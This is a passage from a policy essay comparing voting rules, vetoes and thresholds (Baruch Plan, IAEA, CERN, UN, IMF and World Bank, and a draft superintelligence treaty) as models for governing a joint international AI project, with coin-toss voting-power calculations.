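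In September, Russia objected to the agenda in the Security Council in New York, which caused a delay at the start of one meeting. In November it used much the same tactic at the conference in Geneva, which worked by consensus, and the conference lost a week. Consensus usually covers procedure as well as substance, so a member that dislikes a proposal can keep it from formally coming up instead of having to defend a vote against it.

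The consensus rule was not the only obstacle. Two EU diplomats said that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. A majority vote could have produced a treaty over their objections, but probably one without many of the states that build the weapons. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of two earlier weapons treaties. After the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines, governments negotiated a ban elsewhere and signed it in Ottawa in 1997, and a treaty on cluster munitions followed in 2008. Those governments could leave a blocked forum and proceed without the great powers because a treaty needs only signatures, but partners who walked out of an AI project would have to find another supply of chips.

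Deadlock in Geneva benefited the states already developing the weapons, because without an agreement they could carry on. In a joint AI project, a new training run doesn't start without an agreement. A consensus rule would therefore favour the most cautious member, and the member in the greatest hurry, quite possibly the lead state, would have to make the concessions.

### The Baruch Plan: a lead state offers to give up the veto

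The closest historical parallel to a joint AI project with an American lead is a US proposal from 1946. The United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed to hand the whole technology to an international body in which no state, including itself, could veto punishment.

The idea began with the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the State Department published in March 1946. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and license the harmless uses to national governments. Since no country could lawfully do the dangerous work itself, any attempt would give the others early warning. The authority would develop the technology and enforce the rules, like the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose for AI.

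President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN, and Baruch added swift and certain punishment for any state that built a bomb or seized one of the authority's plants. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once an adequate system of control was working.

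Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite sequence. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and then arrange controls. Gromyko also refused any change to the veto. The Commission, made up of the Security Council's eleven members at the time and Canada, approved a report based on the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report still needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union vetoed it there in June 1948. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

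The United States could make such an offer because it hardly needed the veto. In the UN of 1946 it could count on a majority, as the vote of ten to none showed. The Soviet Union could count on only two or three votes, so the same change would have exposed it to punishment whenever the Americans and their friends agreed on it. A state that expects to win anyway loses little by giving up a veto, as the coin-toss figures for friendly partners suggested. In an AI project with close allies, the United States might be in a similar position at first, but less so if the project admitted members it could not rely on.

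The veto clause was probably only one reason the plan failed. Each side's timetable would have left the other exposed during the transition. The American timetable let the United States keep its bombs while inspectors worked on Soviet territory, while the Soviet timetable required it to destroy them before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. Stalin had also ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and had little reason to stop it for an authority he expected his rivals to run.

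Acheson had opposed the clause from the start because he thought punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rule. If the Soviet Union had broken the agreement, the other states would have had to decide whether to fight, and a veto at the UN would hardly have settled that question. An AI project that adopted "no veto on penalties" would face the same difficulty if the member it wanted to punish had the data centres.

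### One veto or nine

Under unanimity in the nine-state example, the eight partners can never outvote the lead state. But the lead state's proposal passes only if all eight vote for it, which is one of the 256 ways they can vote.

If only the lead state has a veto and a proposal needs five of the nine votes, the lead state must find four partners. It fails to do so in 93 of the 256 cases, or 36%, but the partners still can't outvote it. This table shows how the risks change as more members get a veto. The threshold is five votes and an "ordinary partner" is one without a veto, except in the last row, where every member has a veto.

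| Members with a veto | Proposal passes | Lead outvoted, if it votes no | Lead blocked, if it votes yes | Ordinary partner's voting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 36% | 27% |
| Lead state | 32% | 0% | 36% | 14% |
| Lead state and one partner | 19% | 0% | 61% | 6% |
| Lead state and two partners | 11% | 0% | 78% | 2% |
| All nine (unanimity) | 0.2% | 0% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Giving the lead state a veto removes its risk of being outvoted but does not change its risk of being blocked. Each partner's voting power falls from 27% to 14%, because its vote can no longer matter when the lead state opposes a proposal, though weighted voting by contribution would leave the partners with no voting power at all. Five partners acting together can still prevent a training run that alarms them, but without the lead state's agreement they cannot halt one that has permission to continue.

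The lead state runs into trouble when another state demands a veto too. The Netherlands or Japan might reasonably argue that the project can't get chips without its suppliers, much as the Soviet Union and Britain could argue in 1945 that no security system would work without them. One extra veto raises the lead state's chance of being blocked from 36% to 61%. It also more than halves the voting power of every partner without a veto. Those partners may resist a second veto even if the lead state is willing to accept one to secure a supplier it needs.

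The coin toss exaggerates the danger of unanimity or consensus among friendly governments. If each of the eight partners independently objects to one proposal in ten, 43% of the lead state's proposals pass. If each objects to one in a hundred, 92% pass, which a lead state might find tolerable. But with 127 other parties, as in the weapons convention, only 28% would pass at the same one-in-a-hundred rate of objection.

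Objections are not random, though, because partners can use them to bargain. Under consensus, each of the eight partners can hold out for a data centre or a larger share of the computing power, and do so again at the next budget. If only the lead state had a veto, it could turn to another partner whenever one asked for too much.

### A veto in a treaty to halt superintelligence

In these examples a veto mostly keeps something from being built or done, but its effect changes when the default is a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the full text of a draft treaty in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. The treaty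 would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations and put runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> under supervision.

An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern the agreement. It would decide by consensus, so nothing would change if the two disagreed. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the technical rules. Either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues wanted a body that could respond quickly to new developments but could not bind either power against its will.

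On the main question, deadlock keeps the ban in place, because the treaty sets the limit from the first day and either power could veto raising it. Deadlock also blocks individual training runs in the supervised range, which need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A government that wanted to build superintelligence could not get permission by blocking decisions, so it would have to persuade its rival, cheat or leave the treaty.

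But deadlock makes it harder to tighten the ban. If the technical body sees a sudden danger, the Director-General can lower the limit immediately without anyone's approval. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and a single veto can block approval. The Director-General might be able to order the same reduction again, because the article on emergency changes sets no limit on repeating it. However, the general veto over the technical body might let a member cancel it immediately. The draft would need to settle both points.

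A fixed computing limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run at the legal limit two years after signing could match one nine times as large on the day of signing. If the two governments could not agree to lower the limit, it would stay in the treaty but provide much less protection. To slow this, the treaty also bans research into more efficient training, so the computing limit depends on the research ban to remain effective.

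Requiring consensus is most awkward for inspections. If one party suspects a secret site, the Executive Council must agree by consensus to send inspectors, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. The AI treaty could adopt the same rule, though with only two Council members it would need another way to keep the suspect from deciding. As drafted, it relies heavily on each power's spies and satellites, which don't need permission.

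The draft also leaves enforcement outside the veto. Any party with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence may take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to seizing chips and bombing data centres. Baruch wanted collective punishment that no state could veto, whereas this draft lets a single state act first and has the Executive Council review the action afterwards. If that state sits on the Council, the consensus rule seems to let it block any finding against itself, a protection that a smaller country would not have.

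Most of the treaty's members would have no vote. Scher and colleagues hope that nearly every country will join, and they allow for a larger Executive Council, but they keep it small so that few governments need to agree to a change. Amendments take effect once the Council reaches consensus. Other parties may suggest amendments, attend some discussions by invitation and come to a review conference every three years. A country that joined to escape one set of limits on its computing could then come under stricter ones without having had a vote.

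## One state, one vote: the IAEA General Conference and the new AI bodies

Belfield used the IAEA's General Conference as his model of a body with equal votes, where other members could outvote the US government. They have done so, but the Conference can impose very little because the agency's founders left most decisions to a smaller board on which the most advanced nuclear countries have reserved seats.

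### What the General Conference can decide

The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. Its roughly 180 members meet every year in Vienna at the General Conference. Under Article V of the IAEA Statute, each member has one vote, and a majority of those "present and voting" settles most questions. Decisions on finance, amendments to the Statute, and the suspension of a member that persistently violates it require a two-thirds majority. The Conference can add subjects to this list by simple majority, so a minority that wants the protection of a higher threshold can't secure it alone.

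At the General Conference, states that abstain don't count as voting. If 100 delegations are in the room and 40 abstain, 31 votes are enough to pass an ordinary resolution. More than half of all members must attend, but there is no minimum number of yes votes. An abstention therefore hurts a resolution less than a no vote does. In the Security Council, an elected member's abstention has the same effect as a no vote, because a proposal always needs nine yes votes.

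The Conference may discuss anything within the scope of the Statute and send recommendations to the members or to the Board of Governors. Beyond that, it mostly accepts or rejects what the Board proposes. It admits and suspends members only on the Board's recommendation, and it approves the Board's choice of Director General. If it rejects the budget, the Board writes another one, and the Conference can't substitute its own.

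An amendment could hurt a lead state more. Once two thirds of those voting approve it and two thirds of all members ratify it, it binds every member, including those that voted no. No state can veto an amendment, not even the largest contributor, but the Statute lets a member that won't accept one withdraw by written notice. In practice, the ratification requirement protects everyone fairly well. The Conference voted in 1999 to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, but 25 years later too few governments had ratified the change for it to take effect.

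### The Board of Governors

Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", then adds the most advanced member from any of eight world regions that the ten don't cover. In practice this fills 13 of the 35 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, mostly by regional quota, and nearly all of them can't hold the same kind of seat for two terms in a row. The leading nuclear states keep their seats year after year because they sit on the Board that designates them.

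The Board carries out the agency's functions. It approves projects, supervises the Director General and decides whether a state has broken its inspection commitments. If it finds a violation, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials. The General Conference approves most of the agency's reports to the United Nations, but the Statute exempts reports of violations, so the wider membership can't block them.

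In June 2025, for instance, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, as the United States wanted. Penalties tougher than a loss of assistance, such as sanctions, were still up to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto them.

Each member of the Board also has one vote, and none has a veto. The reserved seat guarantees only that the United States can take part in every decision. The Board sets the size of the budget by a two-thirds majority and decides everything else by a simple majority, so even if all 35 members voted, 18 governments could outvote the United States on a training programme or a finding of non-compliance.

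An AI project could have the same two levels. All members would debate and make recommendations with equal votes, while a small board with permanent places for the states that supply chips, computing power and models would decide on training runs. Suppliers such as the Netherlands and Japan would benefit, but the United States would gain less than it might expect. Under the coin-toss measure, the other members of a five-member board with equal votes and a simple majority would outvote it in 31% of the cases where it votes no, compared with 36% among nine members. They would block it just as often when it votes yes.

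### The pool that members could fill as they liked

The IAEA Statute also has rules for shared resources, which are closer to the work of a joint AI project than inspections are. The founders imagined that countries with uranium and plutonium would give some to the agency, which would supply it to others for peaceful research and power. The Board would decide how to use the material, and donors could not require the agency to keep their contributions separate or reserve them for particular projects. The agency also had to spread its stores so that no one country or region held a large amount. Forethought's plan similarly puts half of the computing power outside the United States.

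A member that delivered nuclear material to the IAEA gave up control of it to a Board on which that member had one vote. But the Statute let each member decide how much to offer. Governments mostly preferred to sell reactors and fuel directly to each other, on their own terms, and the IAEA's pool of material stayed small. Equal voting may have been one reason, but uranium also turned out to be more plentiful than people had feared in the 1950s. The precedent is still awkward for anyone who wants the United States to put most of the chips into a common store, because a lead state that is wary of equal voting can contribute less before it ever loses a vote.

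### The votes on Israel's nuclear capabilities

The United States suffered its best-documented defeat in the General Conference on 18 September 2009. Arab states had proposed a resolution on Israel, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies had lobbied to continue an 18-year practice of debating the matter without a vote, according to The Himalayan Times' *Nuclear conference slams Israel*.

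The IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2009) shows that Canada first moved to adjourn the debate, which would have stopped any action on the resolution that year. The American delegate supported the motion, arguing that a second text was redundant because the Conference had called the day before for all states in the region to join the treaty. Jordan and Syria spoke against the motion, and it failed by 45 votes to 53, with 15 abstentions. Sweden then asked for a break so that the European Union's members could consult, but the request failed on a tie, 49 to 49. After these votes, the Conference adopted the resolution by 49 votes to 45, with 16 abstentions.

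The same 44 states voted with the United States on both roll calls. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Nigeria, Peru and Uruguay had refused to cut off the debate, but they abstained on the resolution itself. If any four of them had voted no, the vote would have tied again and the resolution would have failed. The resolution passed with support from about a third of the agency's members at the time and fewer than half the delegations that took part in the vote. Under a two-thirds rule, it would have needed 63 of the 94 votes cast.

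The IAEA's 2009 resolution *Israeli nuclear capabilities* "calls upon" Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. It urges the Director General to work towards that and asks for a report the next year. Israel's delegate told the meeting that Israel would not cooperate with the resolution in any way, and Israel has not joined the treaty since. The resolution's passage was a defeat that embarrassed Washington and pleased Iran, but no inspectors or nuclear material moved as a result.

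A year later the vote went the other way. The American president had asked the Arab states to drop their draft, but they persisted and lost, according to an Israeli embassy statement welcoming the result in J-Wire's *From the Embassy*. Later defeats were clearer. Fox News' *Arab-backed resolution singling out Israel defeated at annual meeting* gives the 2014 tally, and Human Rights Voices' *UN nuclear conference votes down anti-Israel resolution* gives the 2015 tally.

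| Vote in the General Conference | Yes | No | Abstained | Outcome for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion to adjourn the debate, 2009 | 45 | 53 | 15 | Blocked |
| Resolution on Israel, 2009 | 49 | 45 | 16 | Outvoted |
| Resolution on Israel, 2014 | 45 | 58 | 27 | Won |
| Resolution on Israel, 2015 | 43 | 61 | 33 | Won |

Between 2009 and 2015 the Arab states' side lost only six votes, while the American side gained sixteen. Much of that gain probably came from governments that had abstained or stayed away before. If 94 states each voted by coin toss, any one state's vote, whether the United States' or Monaco's, would be decisive about 8% of the time. But a powerful state can also use aid, trade and security guarantees to bargain for other states' votes, which Monaco has little ability to do. The 8% figure doesn't include this influence.

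The procedural votes also mattered more than they seem to, because under a simple majority rule the side with more votes controls the procedure as well as the substance. The United States wanted no vote at all, and under a consensus rule a single objection would have prevented one. The stakes for the United States were low compared with an order to halt a training run, yet it had suspended its participation in the agency in 1982 after a Conference vote against Israel.

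### How often a lead state would lose with equal votes

If a project with real powers used equal voting, the lead state in the nine-state example would pay 52% of the cost and have 11% of the votes. The following figures again assume that each state votes by coin toss and nobody abstains.

| Yes votes needed, out of nine | Proposal passes | Lead outvoted, if it votes no | Lead blocked, if it votes yes | Each member's voting power |
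|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five (simple majority) | 50% | 36% | 36% | 27% |
| Six (two thirds) | 25% | 14% | 64% | 22% |
| Seven | 9% | 4% | 86% | 11% |
| Eight | 2% | 0.4% | 96% | 3% |

Raising the threshold from five votes to six makes a hostile decision, such as an order to release the model weights, much less likely. But the lead state then needs five partners instead of four to start a training run.

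The results change a lot if the partners tend to agree with the lead state. If each partner independently agrees with it four times out of five, a simple majority rule lets the partners outvote it in 1% of cases and block it in 1%. Under the two-thirds rule, which requires six votes, the figures are 0.1% and 6%. If each partner agrees with it only three times out of five, both figures are 17% under a simple majority, and they are 5% and 41% under the two-thirds rule. Close allies might well agree four times out of five on budgets and suppliers. How often they would agree on whether a model is safe to deploy is much harder to guess, because there is no record of such votes.

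Partners might also vote together. In 2009 Lebanon spoke for the Arab states, Egypt for the Non-Aligned Movement and Sweden for the European Union. All 27 EU members voted alike on both roll calls and supplied 60% of the votes on the American side. Suppose five partners in the nine-state project meet before each vote and all vote as most of them prefer. Three of them, together paying 18% of the cost, could then decide every vote, and the lead state would have no voting power. Requiring six votes would help, because the five would need one more member to pass anything, though they could still block any proposal.

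Equal voting also makes the definition of a member important. Seven countries and the European Commission back the European Future AI Initiative. Those countries would have seven votes to America's one if they joined a larger project separately, but only one vote between them if they joined as a single member, which would give them much less reason to join. An American negotiator would presumably want to settle the membership list before accepting equal votes.

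### Why CERN's members put up with equal votes

CERN, which many AI proposals cite as a model, also has equal votes. CERN's *Our Governance* explains that each member state has one vote on the Council and that most decisions need only a simple majority, although the Council aims for near-unanimity. The Council approves the research programme, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General. Unlike the IAEA's General Conference, it runs a very expensive shared machine, and it has done so with equal votes since 1954.

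Germany is the largest contributor and pays about a fifth of the budget, but it has only one of the 25 votes, or 4%. If every other member voted by coin toss, Germany's vote would decide the outcome 16% of the time, as often as Estonia's. Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy together pay more than half of the budget, and the other 21 members could easily outvote them.

CERN's members tend not to outvote their large contributors, even though each state has one vote. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 member states at the time voted to build the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Germany and the United Kingdom held back because they wanted France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory and gain from its spending, to pay more. The 17 could have closed the matter there, but the Council kept the vote open for six months, until the two host countries offered extra money and the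 members agreed to hold down the budget. The Council then approved the collider unanimously. Germany and the United Kingdom got better terms with only two votes because the other members did not want to build the collider without them.

In practice, large contributors to CERN have much more influence than equal voting gives them. Equal voting is also easier for them to accept because none of them is a lead state. Germany pays only a fifth of the budget, and no European government has seriously wanted to build a collider like CERN's alone. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so a country that loses a vote on the next experiment can still read the findings and doesn't have to worry that its partners have voted to give away a weapon.

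None of this carries over well to a project in which the United States pays half, could continue alone, and regards the product as vital to its security. It is better suited to a project without the United States, such as the European Future AI Initiative. That project has no lead state, so equal votes with a strong habit of consensus might work roughly as they do at CERN, although commercial rivalry over an AI model would make consensus harder to maintain than it has been in particle physics.

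### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In 2026 China accepted equal voting in an AI body it created. Representatives of China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that the first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania.

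By early November there were 38 founding members. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of the 38 to do so. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it then needed two more.

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. The organisation's functions are to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, help members build their own capacity, coordinate standards and national strategies, and support open-source development. It covers only civilian AI. It may earn revenue from cooperative projects, but none of these functions involves training a frontier model with members' money, so it is not a joint AI project.

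At least two thirds of all members must attend a session of the organisation's Council. The Council tries for consensus, and if every effort to reach it fails, it decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. China, which proposed and hosts the organisation, therefore has no veto.

Magliveras worries that very few votes might be enough to carry a decision. He calculates that any 13 of 29 members could do so, but the number seems to be 14. Two thirds of 29 is 19.3, so 20 members must attend, and two thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a proposal needs 14 votes if all 20 vote for or against. Thirteen are enough only if at least one of the 20 abstains and the organisation, like the IAEA, doesn't count abstentions. He also warns that if only three members had ratified, two could meet and one could decide. By the same arithmetic, both would have to vote yes unless one abstained.

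| Members | Needed for a session | Yes votes needed at the smallest session | Yes votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

His broader point still holds. In an organisation of 38 members, 18 governments could adopt a decision for everyone at a poorly attended session. If only three states have ratified and China is one of them, the other two can outvote it. The IAEA's founders were more careful. Their Statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. If any three states could bring an AI project's treaty into force, the project might begin with no chips.

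If all 38 members voted and each decided by coin toss, the others would outvote China on 1% of the proposals it opposed and block 98% of the proposals it supported. China would need twelve other states to join it to stop a decision. This is nearly worthless as a forecast, since members that joined a Chinese organisation, many of them hoping for Chinese technology, will not vote at random. But it does show that the rule makes proposals easier to block than to pass. China has given up the certainty of stopping what it dislikes, but with every member voting, 26 of the other 37 would have to vote against China to force something through.

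China probably agreed to an equal vote for much the same reason that the United States could offer in 1946 to give up its veto over punishments for atomic violations, when it expected to be in the majority anyway. An equal vote also appeals to countries in Africa and Asia that have little say in the IMF or over American AI policy. The stakes are modest too. Magliveras thinks the organisation might one day produce legally binding principles without a further treaty, but the functions he describes are coordination and sharing, with no inspectors or penalties, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

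China will also have influence beyond its vote. Members pay according to classes borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, under which larger economies pay more. The organisation can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. A host country that pays for the programmes members like best may find it easy to get their agreement.

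### The 2026 votes on AI at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly is the largest body with equal votes, and the United States was outvoted there on AI at least twice in 2026. In February the Assembly approved the 40 members of a new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, along with China and Russia.

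The second vote was much closer. On 25 November the Assembly's Second Committee, in which all members discuss economic questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance that Russia had introduced, by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, the text affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI and addresses support for the scientific panel and for a yearly global dialogue on AI governance.

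This time other countries joined the United States in opposing the draft. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union wanted to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Japan, Norway and Switzerland also voted no. Most of the countries that could plausibly join an American-led AI project therefore sided with the United States. Many of them had voted against the American position on the panel nine months earlier, so a model that treats each ally as either loyal or not would get one of the two votes badly wrong.

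The 79 countries in favour made up 58% of those voting yes or no, but only 43% of those that took part. The draft would have failed under the Shanghai organisation's two-thirds rule. The committee also approved a trade resolution that day by 134 votes to 3, with only the United States, Argentina and Israel opposed. American diplomats routinely lose votes in the Assembly, and these losses seem to do the United States little harm.

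The draft still had to go to the full Assembly, which can only recommend an AI policy to governments and can't order a company to stop a training run. Magliveras points out that the UN's current AI initiatives can't produce binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty that would. The Assembly was able to appoint the panel over American objections, and the panel's scientists can now publish findings that other governments may use.

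The UN General Assembly has binding power over the UN's budget. Under the UN Charter, it decides by a two-thirds majority what each member owes, and the largest contributor has one vote in 193. The United States, which pays more than a fifth of the regular budget, objected for years that countries contributing almost nothing could vote to spend its money. In 1986 the Assembly kept the voting rule but agreed to seek the broadest possible agreement on the budget before any vote. It has usually adopted budgets by consensus since then.

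## Weighted voting: the IMF and the World Bank

In the IMF and the World Bank, a state that pays in more gets more votes. The United States has about a sixth of the votes in the IMF, compared with one of 193 votes on the UN budget. The other members can outvote it on a loan, but they need its support to change the Fund's basic rules or its members' quotas, because those decisions require 85% of the votes. Belfield's outline of this model leaves out the voting thresholds, which give the United States most of its formal protection.

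### How an IMF member gets its votes

The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Each of its 191 members has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and guides how much it can borrow. The Fund measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit whose value depends on a basket of major currencies. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes. A reform agreed in 2008 fixed the share of basic votes at 5.502% of all votes, according to an IMF note on quotas.

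According to appendices to the IMF's 2025 annual report, members held a total of 5,041,052 votes at the end of April 2025. About 277,000 of these were basic votes, or 1,452 for each member. The United States' quota of 82,994.2 million SDRs gave it another 829,942 votes, for a total of 831,394, or 16.49%. Without basic votes, its share would have been 17.4%. Tuvalu's quota gave it only 25 votes, so nearly all of its 1,477 votes were basic.

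| Member | Votes, April 2025 | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 831,394 | 16.49% |
| Japan | 309,657 | 6.14% |
| China | 306,281 | 6.08% |
| Germany | 267,796 | 5.31% |
| India | 132,596 | 2.63% |
| Tuvalu | 1,477 | 0.03% |

The IMF's founders gave each member 250 basic votes, which together made up about 11% of all votes. Because that number stayed the same while quotas grew, basic votes had shrunk to about 2% of the total by the 2000s. The 2008 reform therefore fixed basic votes as a percentage of the total instead. In an AI project that fixed the number, basic votes could shrink much faster. If they began as 5% of the total and the votes earned by contributions then grew tenfold with the next generation of chips, basic votes would fall to about 0.5%.

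A formula guides the size of each quota. It combines four measures, each expressed as the country's share of the world total:

**(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)<sup>0.95</sup>**

The GDP figure combines GDP at market exchange rates with GDP adjusted for local prices. Openness measures payments to and from other countries, variability measures how much a country's receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are the country's official holdings of foreign currency and gold. A hypothetical country with 4% of the world's GDP, 6% of its openness, 5% of its variability and 2% of its reserves would score 4.65% before the exponent is applied. The exponent slightly favours small countries. If one country scores 100 times as much as another before the exponent is applied, it scores only 79 times as much afterwards. The Fund then scales the results to add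 up to 100%.

Governments negotiate the actual quotas and treat the formula as a starting point. Politics shaped even the first formula. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who wrote it in the 1940s, later recalled that his superior, Harry Dexter White, had told him roughly what quotas it should produce for the main wartime allies. Mikesell then looked for economic measures and weights that would give those results. China now produces about a sixth of the world's output but has 6% of the votes. *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (Congressional Research Service, June 2026) contrasts the country's economic rise with its "static voting power".

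### The three thresholds

Most IMF decisions, including loans, need only a simple majority of the votes cast, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. More important decisions need a larger share of all the votes that members hold, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Matters such as how the Fund invests its money need 70%, while changes to quotas and sales of the Fund's gold need 85%. Amendments to its founding treaty need the support of both 85% of the votes and three fifths of the members.

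The United States has 16.49% of the votes and can block any decision that needs 85%, because the other members together have only 83.51%. No other member can do this alone. To block a decision that needs 70%, the United States needs allies with another 13.5% of the votes. Japan and China together have only 12.2%, so the United States would need at least three allies.

Groups of members also have a veto if they vote together. The 27 members of the European Union hold 25.5% of the votes, about one and a half times the United States' share. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together hold 14.1%, slightly less than they would need for a veto. A partner with 6% of the votes in an AI project might care less about its own share than about whether it could find two or three others to vote with.

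The United States has kept its veto over amendments at the IMF and the World Bank because the share of votes needed to pass them has risen. It held about a third of the IMF's votes at the founding, when amendments needed 80%. As its share fell towards 20%, the members raised the threshold to 85%, in 1978 at the IMF and in 1989 at the World Bank. The change let other states gain votes without ending the American veto, but it also made it easier for them to block an amendment that the United States wanted.

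### How directors cast their votes

An Executive Board of 25 directors runs the IMF from day to day. In April 2025, the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia each had its own director. The other members represented on the Board shared directors in groups called constituencies. A director who represents a constituency can't split the constituency's votes.

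Canada shares a director with Ireland and ten Caribbean and Central American countries, and has 66% of the group's votes. If Canada backs a loan and all the others oppose it, the director can still cast all 169,962 of the group's votes in favour. Smaller countries get a director who has to listen to them, but their votes may count towards a decision they dislike. The three directors who represent most of sub-Saharan Africa have 4.6% of the votes between them.

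Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) reports that the Board usually decides by consensus and keeps votes to a minimum. The chair judges from the discussion whether directors with enough votes support the proposal, though any director can ask for a formal vote. A single objection doesn't stop a loan, whereas it can block a decision at the weapons talks in Geneva. Forethought cites a 1980 study by the legal scholar Stephen Zamora, who thought that organisations with weighted votes reached consensus more often than others. He attributed this to their narrow purposes, objective criteria and capable staff.

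An objection from the largest member doesn't always stop a decision either. In December 2019 the World Bank adopted a plan to keep lending to China, although the US Treasury objected. The United States continued to press the Bank, and in October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent welcomed plans to phase out lending to China and Poland, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

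### Where the World Bank differs

The World Bank lends for development and has several arms, each with its own votes. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) lends mainly to middle-income countries. Each member has one vote per share, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Basic votes make up 5.55% of the total and favour small states. The World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* lists Japan with 7.25% of the subscribed capital but 6.88% of the votes, and Kiribati with 0.03% of the capital but 0.06% of the votes.

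The formula that guides IBRD shares gives 80% of the weight to GDP and 20% to contributions to the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank arm that helps the poorest countries. Recent contributions count for more than old ones. The IMF's formula has no comparable component, so a government can't earn a larger IMF quota by giving to poor countries.

On 1 April 2026 the United States had 16.05% of the votes in the IBRD, according to the World Bank's *United States* (2026). It can therefore block changes to the IBRD's founding treaty, which need 85% of the votes. But an increase in the IBRD's capital needs only 75%, and the United States couldn't block one even with Japan's help. At the end of 2025 it had only 9.56% of the votes in IDA, where amendments need 80%, so it has no veto there.

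The shares can also overstate what members have paid. About 94% of the IBRD's subscribed capital is a guarantee that members would have to honour only if the bank could not meet its debts. In an AI project, the equivalent would be giving members votes for promising to supply chips later. A lead state paying for a data centre now would probably object.

### Leech's calculations of voting power

In *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (2002), the British economist Dennis Leech applied the coin-toss measure to the IMF's 1999 distribution of votes. The United States had about 17% of the votes but a considerably larger share of the power over ordinary decisions. The special majorities required for some other decisions greatly reduced this power, leaving the United States with little more than a veto, and severely limited the Fund's ability to act. Leech recommended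 that the IMF decide everything by simple majority.

The April 2025 votes follow the same pattern. These figures are based on the assumption that each of the 25 directors is equally likely to vote yes or no.

| Votes needed | US outvoted, if it votes no | US blocked, if it votes yes | US voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 18% | 18% | 63% |
| 70% | under 0.1% | 91% | 9% |
| 85% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

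If directors voted by coin toss under a simple majority, the American director's vote would be decisive 63% of the time, although it is only 16.5% of the total. The other 24 directors' votes would usually split fairly evenly, so the large American block would usually decide the result. Japan, with 6.1% of the votes, would be decisive about 18% of the time. So the United States has 2.7 times as many votes as Japan but 3.5 times as much voting power.

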